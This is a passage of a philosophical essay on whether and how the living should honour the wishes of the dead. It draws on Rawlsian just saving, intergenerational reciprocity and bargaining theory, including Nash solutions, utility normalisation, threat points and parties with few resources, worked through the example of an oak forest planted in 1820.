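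One reader of *What We Owe the Past* doubted that even setting an example was worth the effort. The reader argued that people who want something to happen after their death would do better to work on it now, or to persuade others that it is worth doing, than to carry out other people's wishes in the hope of strengthening a norm. The same objection applies to correlation. If the owner could get a better result by spending the same 2 units on persuading his successors, his own wishes would give him no reason to spare the oaks.

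### Rawls on saving for later generations

Political philosophers face a similar problem when they ask what each generation owes the next. Brandstedt (2016), in *The Savings Problem in the Original Position*, calls it the non-reciprocity problem. Present people can affect people in the distant future, who can do nothing for them in return. This is awkward for anyone who sees justice as fair exchange, such as David Gauthier, who bases morality on bargains for mutual advantage, or John Rawls, who regards society as a system of cooperation that lasts from one generation to the next.

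Rawls derives principles of justice from the original position, an imagined meeting where people choose rules for their society without knowing who they will be in it. They want to do as well as possible for themselves. They don't know which generation they belong to, but they know they all belong to the same one. In 1971 Rawls saw that such people would apparently save nothing for the future. Earlier generations have either saved or not, and Brandstedt quotes Rawls's conclusion that "there is nothing the parties can do now to affect that". Whatever they have inherited, they will be better off keeping all of it.

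One remedy would be to invite every generation to the meeting, but Rawls thought this would stretch the imagination too far. Mogensen, in *The good news about just saving*, adds that how much people save affects who is later born, so some participants might vote for a rule under which they would never exist. Rawls first assumed that the parties care about their descendants, which critics thought arbitrary. In his later work he followed a suggestion Jane English made in 1976. The parties are self-interested again, but they must choose a savings principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

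This is very close to the donation ladder with unknown positions. Each generation gives to its successors and hopes to have gained from its predecessors. But it is hard to see why a self-interested person should care what she would want her predecessors to have done, since they have already done it. Mogensen answers that Rawls's original argument assumes causal decision theory. If the parties reason evidentially, choosing to save is evidence that earlier generations saved too. They can then no longer argue that, whatever they had inherited, they would be better off saving nothing, because what they can expect to have inherited depends on what they choose.

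This could also help decide how much to save. Mogensen worries that if the parties simply picked the rate they would most like their predecessors to have followed, they would pick an extremely high one. An evidential reasoner has a reason to choose a lower rate, because a higher rate raises both what she can expect to have inherited and what she has to give up.

Mogensen's parties can treat their choice as evidence because Rawls stipulates that they don't know what they inherited. Real generations do know, so a selfish landowner who reasons evidentially would lose this reason to save once he learned what he had inherited. This isn't a problem for Rawls, who uses the meeting to work out what is just, not what is advantageous. He also assumes that everyone will comply with the principle, whereas players on the ladder have to rely on correlation. Saving helps only successors, so past savers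 gain nothing when people follow the principle now. To benefit them, we would need a different principle, such as honouring the wishes of the dead as we would want later generations to honour ours.

### Debts that pass to the next generation

Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, compares generations to walkers who use an uninhabited mountain hut. One possible rule is that they leave it as clean as they would have liked to find it, which is much like Rawls's later principle. Another is that they leave it as clean as they found it. The second rule fits descending reciprocity, the theory that the current generation owes something to the next because it received something from the previous one. Under this theory, each generation must pass on at least as much capital as it inherited, counting institutions, technology and culture as well as material goods.

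Here too, the person who gives and the person who finally benefits may be unable to help each other. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice* sums up the idea as A giving to B, and B giving "back" to C. But B gives because of what she has already received, whether or not her giving is evidence of anything. When the owner sees the forest, he learns that he has a debt to pass on, whereas on the material ladder seeing it takes away his evidential reason to give.

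The theories also differ over what happens if the first generation is generous. Under descending reciprocity, the first generation owes nothing because it received nothing. If it leaves nothing, the second generation owes nothing either, and this can continue indefinitely, much as it does when players on the ladder know their positions. But a single gift from the first generation would create a debt that passed down the whole line. On the ladder, a gift from No. 1 would give No. 2 no selfish reason to pass anything on.

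Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, asks why receiving something should oblige anyone to give something back, and what justifies the choice of who should receive it. The second question is especially relevant to the forest. If the owner owes anyone for it, the obvious person is the planter, and she told him how to repay her. Under descending reciprocity, he owes his successors instead. Only the amount he passes on matters, so he could fell the oaks, invest the money for his successors and owe nothing more. Gosseries also considers an ascending model, in which help goes back to earlier generations, as when people honour the dead.

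Some philosophers argue that later generations can also benefit earlier ones. *Why we need future generations* (2023) argues that future people already affect the well-being of people now alive, partly by giving meaning and value to much of what living people do. Brandstedt similarly proposes that Rawls's parties should want their values to be sustainable, because many projects depend on somebody continuing them. These are good reasons for the living to care about their successors, but not about the dead.

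## How a bargaining solution assigns weights

If the owner accepts one of the arguments for cooperating and decides to count the planter's wishes beside his own, he still has to decide how much weight to give them. Oesterheld starts from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which gives the form of the answer but leaves the weights open.

The theorem concerns a compromise function, which is a single utility function that the cooperators agree to maximise instead of their own. Its main assumption is that if every party likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise function ranks the first at least as high as the second. An owner whose compromise broke this rule would sometimes choose something that he and the planter both liked less. If the parties and the compromise all maximise expected utility, it follows that the compromise function is a weighted sum of the parties'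 utility functions, and no weight needs to be negative.

However, any such weights satisfy the assumption. Oesterheld points out that the owner could even put all the weight on his own utility function.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

Treutlein proved that cooperators waste gains unless they all use the same weights, which narrows the choice of weights. Suppose the planter gives her heirs' utility twice the weight of her own. She helps them until one more unit for them would cost her 2. The owner gives her utility the same weight as his own, so he helps her until one more unit for her would cost him 1. If she did 1 unit less for him, she would save 2 and he would lose 1. If he did 1.5 units less for her, he would save 1.5 and she would lose 1.5. Together, these changes would leave each of them half a unit better off. If they had used the same weights, they would have stopped at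 the same rate of exchange and could not both have gained from such a change.

The proof assumes that each party can help the other by a little more or a little less. When the choice is all or nothing, a wide range of weights can lead to the same act. In the earlier figures, if the owner spares the hill, he loses 1 unit of utility and the planter gains 4, so he should spare it whenever her utility counts more than a quarter as much as his. He should therefore spare it whether her utility counts half as much as his or three times as much. The exact weight would matter if he could choose how many oaks to spare and each one meant less to her than the one before.

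The parties also do worse if they each favour themselves. Oesterheld considers two people in symmetrical positions, each of whom can keep something or give the other slightly more. Suppose each can keep 10 units of utility or give the other 12. If both count their own utility one and a half times, each values keeping 10 at 15 and giving 12 at only 12, so both keep and get 10 instead of 12. Oesterheld was fairly confident that biased weights always waste something but had no proof. Treutlein's result proves it for cases where help comes in small steps, because two people who each favour themselves are using different weights.

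Shared weights can still be unfair. If every generation gave the living a thousand times the weight of the dead, no value would be wasted, but the planter would get almost nothing. The weights also have to leave each party better off than it would be without a deal.

### The Nash solution in figures

Bargaining theorists usually first pick an outcome that everybody has a reason to accept, then derive the weights from it. The Nash solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains, where a party's gain is what it gets from the deal minus what it gets at the disagreement point.

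Let *a* be the owner's payoff and *b* the planter's, on new scales unrelated to the earlier figures. Suppose their best deals satisfy *a* + 2*b* = 12, so each extra unit for her lowers his payoff by 2. Without a deal, he would get 2 and she would get 1. The Nash solution maximises (*a* − 2)(*b* − 1). Since *a* is 12 − 2*b*, this product equals (10 − 2*b*)(*b* − 1), which is largest when *b* is 3. He then gets 6 and she gets 3, so he gains 4 and she gains 2.

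To find the weights for this outcome, call his gain *g* and hers *h*. Giving him slightly more raises the product by *h* for each extra unit, and giving her slightly more raises it by *g*. At the Nash solution no available change raises the product, so the same outcome also maximises *h* times his utility plus *g* times hers. Dividing by *gh* gives coefficients of 1/*g* for him and 1/*h* for her, so each party's coefficient is inversely proportional to its gain. Here the coefficients are 1/4 and 1/2, a ratio of 1 to 2. Her coefficient is larger because her gain is smaller, not because the deal favours her.

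Suppose the planter would have planted most of the forest without a deal, out of love for her family, giving the owner 6. The Nash solution now gives him 8 and her 2. She gets less from the bargain because she would have planted most of the forest anyway. His gain is 2 and hers is 1, and the coefficients are still 1 to 2.

### Coefficients, exponents and shares

A party's weight in a bargain can mean its coefficient, its bargaining power or its share of the gains. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) describes a weighted Nash solution for each set of weights on the parties, and equal weights give the ordinary Nash solution. In the usual form of this rule, each party's gain in the Nash product is raised to an exponent that represents its bargaining power. If the owner's exponent is 3/4 and the planter's is 1/4, the deal shifts in the owner's favour even though their disagreement payoffs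 are still 2 and 1.

| Case | Owner gets | Planter gets | Gains | Ratio of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point (2, 1), equal exponents | 6 | 3 | 4 and 2 | 1 to 2 |
| Disagreement point (6, 1), equal exponents | 8 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Disagreement point (2, 1), exponents 3/4 and 1/4 | 8 | 2 | 6 and 1 | 1 to 2 |

If each of her units counts as 2 of his, the disagreement point (2, 1) leaves a surplus of 8 to divide. He gets half of it with equal exponents and three quarters with exponents of 3/4 and 1/4. If the disagreement point is (6, 1), the surplus is 4, and he gets half of it with equal exponents. The coefficients are the same in all three cases.

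The weights do not even determine which deal to choose here. Every deal on the line has *a* + 2*b* = 12, so two people who maximise *a* + 2*b* have no reason to prefer 6 and 3 to 8 and 2, or to 12 and 0. If her coefficient were slightly less than twice his, they would choose 12 and 0.

*A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) contains a similar case. One deal gives the first party 1 and the second a tiny amount, another gives the second party 1 and the first nothing, and the parties can agree on any mixture of the two. Maximising the plain sum of their payoffs gives the first party the full 1, only because the first deal also gives the second party that tiny amount. The Nash solution approaches half each as the amount shrinks. This is a good reason to choose the outcome first and then calculate the coefficients from it, as Treutlein recommends.

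Coefficients also depend on units. If we measured the planter's utility in hundredths, her gain would be 200 instead of 2 and her coefficient 1/200 instead of 1/2, but the deal would be the same. The claim that the dead should count half as much as the living therefore means nothing until somebody chooses a utility scale for each.

It is harder to say where unequal exponents would come from. In models where the parties take turns making offers, the more impatient party has the weaker position, but that doesn't tell us how strong a dead person's position is. In one of Treutlein's examples, the exponents are 3/4 and 1/4 because one kind of party is three times as common as the other. On that approach, past cooperators might get more weight because there are many of them, though people who never cooperated would not count toward the total.

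### The case for Nash's rule

The Nash solution is the only bargaining solution that meets the following four conditions. It must be impossible to make one party better off without making another worse off. Rescaling a party's utility function must not change the deal, and neither must swapping the parties' names. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change it either. Treutlein finds an alternative to this last condition very appealing. Under the alternative, if some parties' payoffs stay fixed and the rest renegotiate among themselves, they should reach the same deal again. Models of haggling also support the Nash solution. When two people alternate offers and talks might collapse at each step, the deal they reach approaches the Nash solution as the risk of collapse shrinks.

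The best-known rival to the Nash solution is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose the planter wanted nothing beyond the hill, so that no deal could give her more than 3. The Nash solution would still be 6 for him and 3 for her, because the deals this rules out are ones they would not have chosen. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give her less because she wants less. She can gain at most 2, while he can gain up to 8 from a deal she would accept. Each gets two thirds of their maximum gain, which leaves him with about 7.33 and her with about 2.33.

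Supporters of this rule think that a party with better prospects should gain more from the bargain. Treutlein disagrees and raises another problem, with parties who want exactly the same thing. Suppose the planter's husband shares all her wishes, and the three are dividing a surplus of 1 between the couple's aims and the owner's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives half to each set of aims, as if the couple were one person. The Nash solution gives two thirds to the couple's aims, as if each of the three had received a third. So under Nash's rule, a wish that many past cooperators shared would get more weight than one that a single person held.

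Treutlein also thinks that cooperators who cannot communicate are more likely to converge on the Nash solution, because it is simple and other civilisations would probably discover it first too. On Earth, searches turn up more than ten times as many papers on Nash's solution as on the other. Treutlein admits that this may be partly because Nash is famous and published first.

The planter could not have used any of this, because she decided more than a century before Nash published his solution. She would have relied on an ordinary sense of a fair return for a forest. Oesterheld thinks such intuitions, which serve people well enough in most negotiations, may also secure many of the benefits of cooperating with people one can never meet. If so, the owner should care more about what a reasonable landowner of 1820 would have expected than about the exact maximum of a product.

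### Putting utilities on a common scale

Harsanyi, writing about social welfare rather than trade, proposed giving everybody's utility the same coefficient. This makes sense only if all the utility functions are on the same scale. But multiplying the planter's utility function by 100 wouldn't change the choices it describes, so her preferences alone don't determine the size of one unit. Normalising a utility function means choosing its scale by some general rule.

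One such rule, range normalisation, scores each party's worst outcome as 0 and best outcome as 1, then adds the parties' scores together. Oesterheld objects that this can leave someone worse off than if there were no deal. For example, if a beggar and a millionaire want different things and their preferences have equal weight, the millionaire devotes half of her resources to the beggar's wishes. In return, he can devote only his few coins to hers, so she has no reason to agree.

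The same thing can happen between people with equal resources. Oesterheld describes one person who cares above all about an outcome that is hardly ever within reach, and another who only divides outcomes into good and bad. On a scale from 0 to 1, most choices barely affect the first person's utility, but they often make a large difference to whether the second gets 0 or 1. The compromise therefore favours the second person nearly all the time. Dead people with grand ambitions would do badly under this rule. If the planter had wanted above all for her family to own the whole county for ever, the oaks on the hill would be a tiny part of her utility range, and the owner's desire for a new roof could easily outweigh them.

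Oesterheld adds that the rule is less neutral than it looks. An owner who adopted it because it favoured him would make an exception for himself, as Dennis did.

Variance normalisation instead rescales each party's utility so that everyone's varies equally across the possible outcomes. Under certain assumptions, this gives all parties the same chance of influencing what the group does. *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, describes another advantage. The rule compensates for some values being hard to benefit by making it especially important to act on the rare occasions when somebody can benefit them a great deal. The values of the dead seem to be hard to benefit in this way, since most of what the planter wanted is now beyond anyone's power, although the hill is an exception.

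Treutlein gives a case in which this rule fails as well. Two players each choose between two acts, so there are four possible outcomes. If each does what suits them best, both get 0. The other three outcomes, with the first player's payoff listed first, are (−3, −1), (−1, 3) and (−4, 2). The two players' payoffs vary by the same amount, so normalising them leaves the players on the same scale. The rule then selects (−1, 3), which has the highest total. This requires the first player to accept a loss for which the second cannot compensate them.

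No outcome in this game is better for both players than having no deal, so the example shows only that variance normalisation can require a sacrifice when there is nothing to trade. But the owner is in much the same position today, since he can give up 1 to give the planter 4, and she can do nothing more for him. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) mentions the same defect in rules that maximise a sum of utilities, which is why theorists don't usually count them as bargaining solutions. Treutlein considers the reply that people might accept such a rule before knowing their own position, but answers that they would still have some beliefs about it and still need to expect a gain.

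### Equal gains

Oesterheld proposes choosing the weights so that everybody expects to gain the same amount from the compromise. The compromise would then be equally attractive to the beggar and the millionaire. A closely related rule in economics is Kalai's egalitarian solution, which *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023) defines as the outcome that makes the worst-off party's utility as high as possible. If an efficient outcome gives everyone the same utility, it must be this one, because any other efficient outcome would leave somebody with less.

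In the bargain where *a* + 2*b* = 12 and the disagreement payoffs are 2 and 1, an equal-gains split gives the owner and the planter 2.67 more each. He gets 4.67 and she gets 3.67, which is better for her than the Nash solution of 6 and 3. But this split treats her unit of utility as equal to his. If we measured her utility in tenths of a unit, equal gains would be 6.67 of his units and 6.67 tenths of one of hers, so he would get 8.67 and she would get 1.67 in the original units. The Nash solution would still be 6 and 3 in those units.

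Oesterheld accepts that equal gains require us to compare one person's utility with another's, which many economists think we cannot do. He argues that a mistake does less harm under equal gains than in a plain sum. If we scale the planter's utility wrongly, some of the gains go to the wrong party, but both parties still gain something.

A rule that is sensitive to scale also has some appeal. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) describes two people bargaining over a single object that one values at $100 and the other at $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the first. A rule that ignores scale must treat this case the same as one in which both value the object at $50, so it discards what we know about how much each would pay.

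We know something similar about the planter if, as in an earlier example, the survival of the oaks was worth 40 acres of planting to her. If 25 extra acres would compensate the owner for leaving the hill alone, then, measured in acres, the oaks' survival mattered more to her than using the hill matters to him. This measure is flawed too, because it would understate how much she cared if she was poor and he is rich. Planting 40 acres would have been a greater hardship for her than for him.

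Even with a common scale, we have to choose a baseline for measuring each party's gain. Oesterheld lists several possibilities, and they would give the owner very different gains. If we compare a world where everyone cooperates with one where nobody does, he gains from the forest and from every road, library and trust fund that people left because they expected later generations to respect their wishes. If we remove only the planter from the compromise, he gains just the forest. If we compare what he can expect given that he cooperates with what he can expect given that he defects, he gains nothing from the planter, because he is an evidential reasoner who has already seen the forest.

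### The outcome without a deal

One natural disagreement point for parties who never negotiate is the outcome in which each makes the best choice for itself. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because no party could do better by changing only its own choice. Treutlein considers it a plausible disagreement point for distant agents, who would each serve only their own values without a bargain.

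In 1953 Nash proposed a different disagreement point, called the threat point, for parties who can make threats. Each party announces what it will do if there is no deal, and chooses that action to improve the deal it gets.

Treutlein gives an example with two players. If each follows their own interest, both get 3. They could get 4 each by cooperating, and the Nash solution gives them this if the disagreement point is this equilibrium. But the second player also has a spiteful option, which would reduce her own payoff from 3 to 2 and the first player's from 3 to −3. If that outcome is the disagreement point instead, the Nash solution gives her 4.75 and him 2.5, which is less than the 3 he would have got if they had never tried to cooperate.

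Treutlein nonetheless finds that a consistent set of beliefs could support this result. If the first player thinks that refusing the deal would bring about the threatened outcome, accepting 2.5 is better for him. Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much to cooperators who never communicate. The second player may be unable to commit to an act that also hurts her, and perhaps a rational first player should refuse to give in to coercion anyway.

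*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, explains that rewarding threats gives everyone an incentive to invent new ways of hurting the others. If parties can pay one another and split the surplus evenly from a threat point, someone can demand $500 for not using a new option that makes no difference to her but that the other party would pay $1,000 to avoid.

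Diffractor traces the problem to the seemingly harmless assumption that having more options can never leave a party with less. The game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, shows why we might drop it. If your car has no steering wheel through no fault of your own, a sensible opponent will swerve. Once you have a steering wheel, your opponent can demand that you swerve some of the time. Similarly, we might make allowances for someone who could not help harming us, but owe nothing to someone who chose to threaten us.

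Diffractor's tentative alternative is to start from an equilibrium and split the surplus evenly from there. Each party's action without a deal would then be its best response to the other's, so neither would be choosing it just to frighten the other. In the two-player example, this would protect the first player from the spiteful option. Diffractor acknowledges that a game can have many equilibria, some of which favour one party, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to more than two parties.

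A commenter defended threat points, arguing that an updateless agent can choose any policy, including carrying out its threats. The commenter also suggested using whatever actually happens when bargaining fails as the disagreement point, but noted that when people reach an agreement, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

Treutlein shows that an equilibrium can also be the wrong disagreement point when there are three parties. In one example, two players who each pursue their own aims get 5 apiece and happen to provide most of the third player's payoff of 15. If the two cooperate with each other, they get 8 each and the third gets 5. They will therefore reject any deal that gives them less than 8, and no deal can give them that much and still leave the third player with 15. The planter could face a similar problem if two heirs inherited the forest together and left the oaks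 standing only because they could not agree on how to divide the timber. She could not rely on the standing oaks as her disagreement point, because the heirs could settle their dispute without her.

### The planter's disagreement point

Threats between the dead and the living would nearly all favour the living. The owner could do worse things to the planter's hill than fell its trees for timber, such as turning it into a rubbish dump. Suppose that, in the bargain where *a* + 2*b* = 12, this would lower her disagreement payoff from 1 to −1 at no cost to him. If we accepted the threat as the disagreement point, the Nash solution would move from 6 and 3 to 8 and 2. She could have made a threat in 1820, perhaps by ordering her executors to burn the whole forest if anyone touched the hill, but she would have needed somebody willing to carry it out after her death. It would be strange if the owner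 could get a better bargain with a dead woman by threatening to do worse things to her hill, which counts in favour of a disagreement point without threats.

Without threats, the planter's disagreement payoff is how well the world goes by her standards if nobody gives her wishes any weight. Her death does not make this payoff zero. If half the hill is too steep for loggers, half the oaks will survive whatever the owner thinks of her, and the bargain can save only the other half. If she also wanted her descendants to be healthy and prosperous, the owner will work towards that for his own reasons. She gains only from wishes that the living could fulfil but would otherwise ignore.

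We also have to decide whether to measure her payoff from 1820 or from today. If she planted only in the hope of a deal, then without one in 1820 there would have been no forest. Compared with that, the original figures for the bequest give her 2 and him 4 if she plants and he spares the hill. Even if the owner could spare just part of the hill, the Nash solution would have him spare all of it. Today the forest exists, and without a deal he fells the oaks, so she gets −2 and he gets 5. If we measure from today, he has nothing to gain from bargaining with her, because any deal would give him at most 5.

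## The weight of a party with little or nothing to offer

The planter can no longer do anything for the owner of the forest. Other parties still have a little to offer, and they can still do well in a bargain. How well they do depends on how a party's weight changes as its resources shrink towards zero.

### A model of shrinking resources

Ada and Ben live so far apart that neither can affect the other's surroundings, but each cares about what happens in both places. Ada has 1 unit of resources and Ben has *b* units, where *b* is at most 1. If someone spends *x* units on Ada's aims in either place, she gets √*x* units of utility from that place, and the same goes for Ben. Returns therefore diminish: the first hundredth of a unit produces 0.1 units of utility, while raising spending from 0.99 to 1 adds only about 0.005. Treutlein makes the same square-root assumption in several of his examples.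 Suppose also that Ada and Ben are each certain that the other will keep to a deal.

Let *s* stand for √*b*. Without a deal, each spends everything on their own aims, so Ada gets 1 and Ben gets *s*. With a deal, both maximise the same weighted sum, in which Ada's utility has a weight of 1 and Ben's has a weight of *w*. This sum is highest if each of them spends *w*² units on Ben's aims for every unit they spend on Ada's. Adding up the results from both places gives

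Ada's payoff = (1 + *s*) / √(1 + *w*²)

Ben's payoff = *w* × (1 + *s*) / √(1 + *w*²).

Under the Nash solution, weights are inversely proportional to gains, so Ben's weight is Ada's gain divided by his:

*w* = (Ada's payoff − 1) / (Ben's payoff − *s*).

Solving this equation for different budgets gives the following results.

| Ben's budget | Ben's weight | Share of all resources spent on Ben's aims | Ada's gain | Ben's gain |
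|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 32% | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 7.5% | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

When Ben has only a hundredth of Ada's resources, he still has more than a quarter of her weight, for two reasons that both follow from diminishing returns. First, a hundredth of a unit produces a tenth as much utility as a whole unit, and Ben can offer Ada nearly all of that tenth because nobody in his place has yet spent anything on her aims. Second, if Ada moves 1% of her budget to Ben's aims, she loses only about 0.005 in utility and he gains 0.1.

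If Ada gives Ben a small weight *w*, she loses about *w*²/2 in her own place and can gain at most *s* from his. The most weight she can give him without losing overall therefore shrinks with the square root of *s*, which is the fourth root of his budget. Halving an already small weight would mean cutting his budget to about a sixteenth.

If utility rose in direct proportion to spending, Ben would have no such protection. He and Ada would have nothing to trade, like the queen and king who want only paperclips and staples.

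Ben's weight falls fastest when he has almost nothing left. Losing his last hundredth of a unit reduces his weight almost as much as losing the first three quarters of a unit did. Once he has nothing, Ada gets 1 without a deal, and anything she used for his aims would leave her with less. Finnveden's condition for a deal between two parties also fails here, because someone who can give nothing has no leverage.

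Even a little remaining power would therefore have helped the planter. If trustees still controlled a small fund for her and could spend it on things the owner wanted, he would have an ordinary reason to bargain with them, and the terms might be quite good for her. Without such a fund, she is in the same position as Ben when his budget is zero.

### Dividing a gain with someone who adds nothing

The answer can change when there are more than two parties. Suppose Ada and Ben can produce 10 units together but nothing separately, and can divide them however they like. A third person, Pia, adds nothing to what anyone can produce.

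If all three are parties to the bargain and get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution maximises the product of their shares, so each gets 3.33. Pia gets a third because a standard bargaining problem allows only full agreement or none, which in effect gives every party a veto. If she refused, Ada and Ben would lose everything they could have made together. Ben got nothing in the earlier model because Ada lost nothing if he refused.

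The more people like Pia there are on the list, the less Ada and Ben get. With 98 of them, Ada and Ben would get 0.1 each. The living are only about 7% of everyone who has ever lived, so if we named all the dead as parties and gave everyone an equal share, the living would keep about 7% of the gains from their own cooperation.

Two ideas from coalition theory give Pia nothing. One is the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they would add if the group assembled in a random order. Whichever of Ada and Ben arrives later adds 10, and each is equally likely to be later, so each gets 5. Pia adds nothing no matter when she arrives, so she gets nothing. Oesterheld mentions the Shapley value as a possible guide when he suggests that a value system's gains should be proportional to the resources its supporters invest. Otherwise, he argues, someone with very common values might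 have little reason to join, since others with the same values are already taking part.

The core is the set of outcomes in which no group could make all its members better off by acting alone. If Pia got anything, Ada and Ben would have less than 10 between them, and both could do better without her, so every outcome in the core gives her nothing. But the core includes every split between Ada and Ben, even 9 and 1, so it doesn't help decide what they owe each other.

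It seems wrong to assume that people who can no longer act have a veto. The planter cannot withhold her consent, and others can cooperate with each other without it. The Shapley value and the core are better models of her position today. Both would give very different results for her if the forest itself counted as part of what the parties produce, which depends on whether the bargain includes contributions made before it.

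### When stronger parties do better alone

Most parties have more to offer the others than Pia does. In an example from Treutlein, two strong players and a weak one each get 3 if they pursue only their own aims. The strong players can get 5 each by cooperating with each other. They are also good at helping the weak player, but the weak player would have to give up 3 units to provide half a unit for each of them.

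The Nash solution gives the strong players about 4.33 each and the weak player about 5.67. The weak player gains twice as much as either of the others while still spending everything on his own aims. The strong players would each do better without him, so Treutlein calls this outcome coalitionally unstable. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also gives the weak player the largest gain.

Treutlein thinks it is unfair for anyone to gain a great deal from a compromise to which they contribute very little. The Nash solution allows this because it depends only on which payoffs the group can reach, not on who makes them possible. Chains of help like the donation circle can produce larger gains than direct exchange, but they can also include parties who help nobody.

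This example has a stable outcome in which the strong players get 5 each and the weak player gets 3, the same as he would get without a deal. Treutlein proves that at least one stable outcome always exists if each person's utility is the sum of what everyone produces for them, and if those left out may form their own groups but make no threats.

He also suggests a disagreement point meant to make the Nash solution stable. Each party would start from the best it could do for itself if the others formed whichever groups were worst for it, again without threats. In this example, however, all three players would still start from 3, so the Nash solution would be the same and the strong players would still want to leave.

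Leaving people out also has a drawback. Cooperators who cannot communicate would have to guess which group the others had in mind, and Treutlein expects this to be difficult. This gives them some reason to prefer one compromise that includes everybody. But that reason helps the planter less, because an owner who decided to cooperate only with living people would have little trouble identifying them, at least on Earth.

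### Doubts about a party's existence and wishes

A party can also have little weight because others doubt that it exists. Treutlein studies this with a very large number of players of two kinds, each with different aims. The two kinds are equally common and have equal resources, but each player thinks that the others are more likely to be of their own kind. Let *q* be the probability a player gives to any other player being of the other kind. With square-root returns, the Nash solution raises each player's expected utility by a proportion of

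√(1 + (*q* / (1 − *q*))²) − 1.

When *q* is small, halving it cuts this gain to about a quarter. Treutlein reproduces an effect Stuart Armstrong had named the double decrease. Each player expects fewer people to help them, and each of those people gives less because they too expect less from helping.

The decline is slower with logarithmic returns, where each doubling of resources adds the same amount of utility. If a player has a billion units to spend, even a small fraction can provide most of the utility the other kind could get. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's "Paretotopia", in which reaching a deal matters far more to everyone than getting a larger share of it. His formulas give the following gains.

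| Probability given to the other kind | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5.4% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9.4% |

As the probability falls from 50% to 10%, the gain shrinks to less than a sixtieth of its original size in one case and to about a tenth in the other. It therefore matters a great deal for past cooperators whether a small part of a large fortune could mostly satisfy their wishes. A wealthy society could keep a thousand hilltops wooded with little of its wealth, but it could not easily satisfy a thousand founders who each wanted their own religion to prevail everywhere.

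In Treutlein's model, doubt that a kind of player exists has the same effect as that player being able to do little for others. So does doubt about whether it reasons superrationally. The owner has no doubt that the planter existed, and the planter told her family which hill she meant. The planter had more to doubt, because she could not be sure that she would have an heir who honoured requests like hers, and this gave her less reason to plant.

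The living are also unsure what most of the dead wanted. A farmhand who died in 1820 probably wanted something for the future, but nobody recorded it. Oesterheld points out that if we are very unsure what a value system contains, it will not influence our decisions much, even if we give it a high weight. Suppose the owner gives the farmhand the same weight as the planter, but thinks the farmhand was as likely to want the hill cleared for pasture as to want it wooded. If the farmhand cared equally strongly either way, the two possibilities cancel out, and his weight makes no difference to what happens to the hill.

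How common a party's values are also matters. In Treutlein's example with exponents of 3/4 and 1/4, one kind of player is three times as common as the other. Without cooperation, the common kind gets 0.75 and the rare kind gets 0.25, because fewer people are working for the rare kind's aims. The Nash solution gives them about 0.92 and 0.39, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.42 for the rare kind, compared with 1 for the common kind. With equal exponents, the rare kind's weight would have been about 0.55.

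These exponents prevent anyone from gaining by relabelling one kind as two identical kinds. But a thousand people with no resources, like Pia, still have nothing to offer, so a larger exponent would not give anyone else a reason to deal with them.

### Wishes that stronger parties share

A party with no weight may still get much of what it wants, because stronger parties may want it too. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines a moral public good as something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as poverty relief, art or environmental protection.

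Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can use their galaxy for simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or for something they all value, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values their own simulations a thousand times as much as the shared good, so acting alone, they would all choose the simulations. But if they all agree to produce the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as one galaxy could provide. Each person values that a thousand times as much as their own simulations.

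People in ordinary contact would be tempted to let others provide the shared good, so Forethought discusses taxes and contracts as ways to prevent this. Cooperation based on correlated decisions removes the temptation, because someone who spends her resources on herself should expect people who reason as she does to do the same. Whether she should contribute to the shared good depends on the ratio of correlated agents who share her widely held values to those who share her personal ones. Agents count for more if their decisions correlate more strongly with hers. If the ratio is 1,000, she should contribute if she values the shared good at more than a thousandth of what she gives up. The authors disagree about how large the ratio is likely to be, because they disagree about how closely people's personal values are tied to how they make decisions.

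Suppose the planter cared about old woodland in general as well as her own hill. If many living people care a little about old woodland, they could cooperate to protect far more of it than she planted. She would get what she wanted from the bargain even though she had no weight in it. However, the bargain would save the oaks on her hill only if they were worth saving as woodland. If another wood nearby was older and cheaper to protect, the living would protect that one instead.

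The wishes most likely to depend on a dead person's own weight are therefore personal ones, such as those about a particular hill, a family name or a style of burial. Two of Oesterheld's rules of thumb for cooperators conflict here. He recommends helping many value systems at once and giving low priority to issues that matter only to a few. But he also suggests giving extra attention to values that cooperators rarely get a chance to serve, since people with such values would otherwise have little reason to take part. The first rule counts against the planter's wish, because it matters to hardly anyone else, while the second counts in its favor, because the owner has a rare opportunity to satisfy it.

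When cooperators want opposite things, Oesterheld thinks that equally strong sides should cancel out. He quotes Toby Ord, who complains that charities on opposite sides of a question waste money trying to defeat each other, and suggests that they could give some of it to a cause they all support. The dead disagreed about a great deal, so cancelling opposed wishes could remove many of theirs from the compromise. If half of a village's past inhabitants wanted the common fenced and half wanted it open, the living could decide that for themselves and put their effort into something both halves wanted, such as clean water.

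Shared values can also harm the dead. Forethought warns that people might converge on goals that are worthless or bad. Even a harmless goal can conflict with what earlier people wanted. Austin Chen's imaginary heirs all love cute animals, and the better they cooperate, the less remains of the rainforests their grandmother paid to protect. Forethought's argument also depends on people caring about each extra unit of a good as much as the one before. Many people seem to divide their spending in fixed proportions instead, and they would not spend more on a shared good because cooperation had made it cheaper.

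### Those outside the bargain

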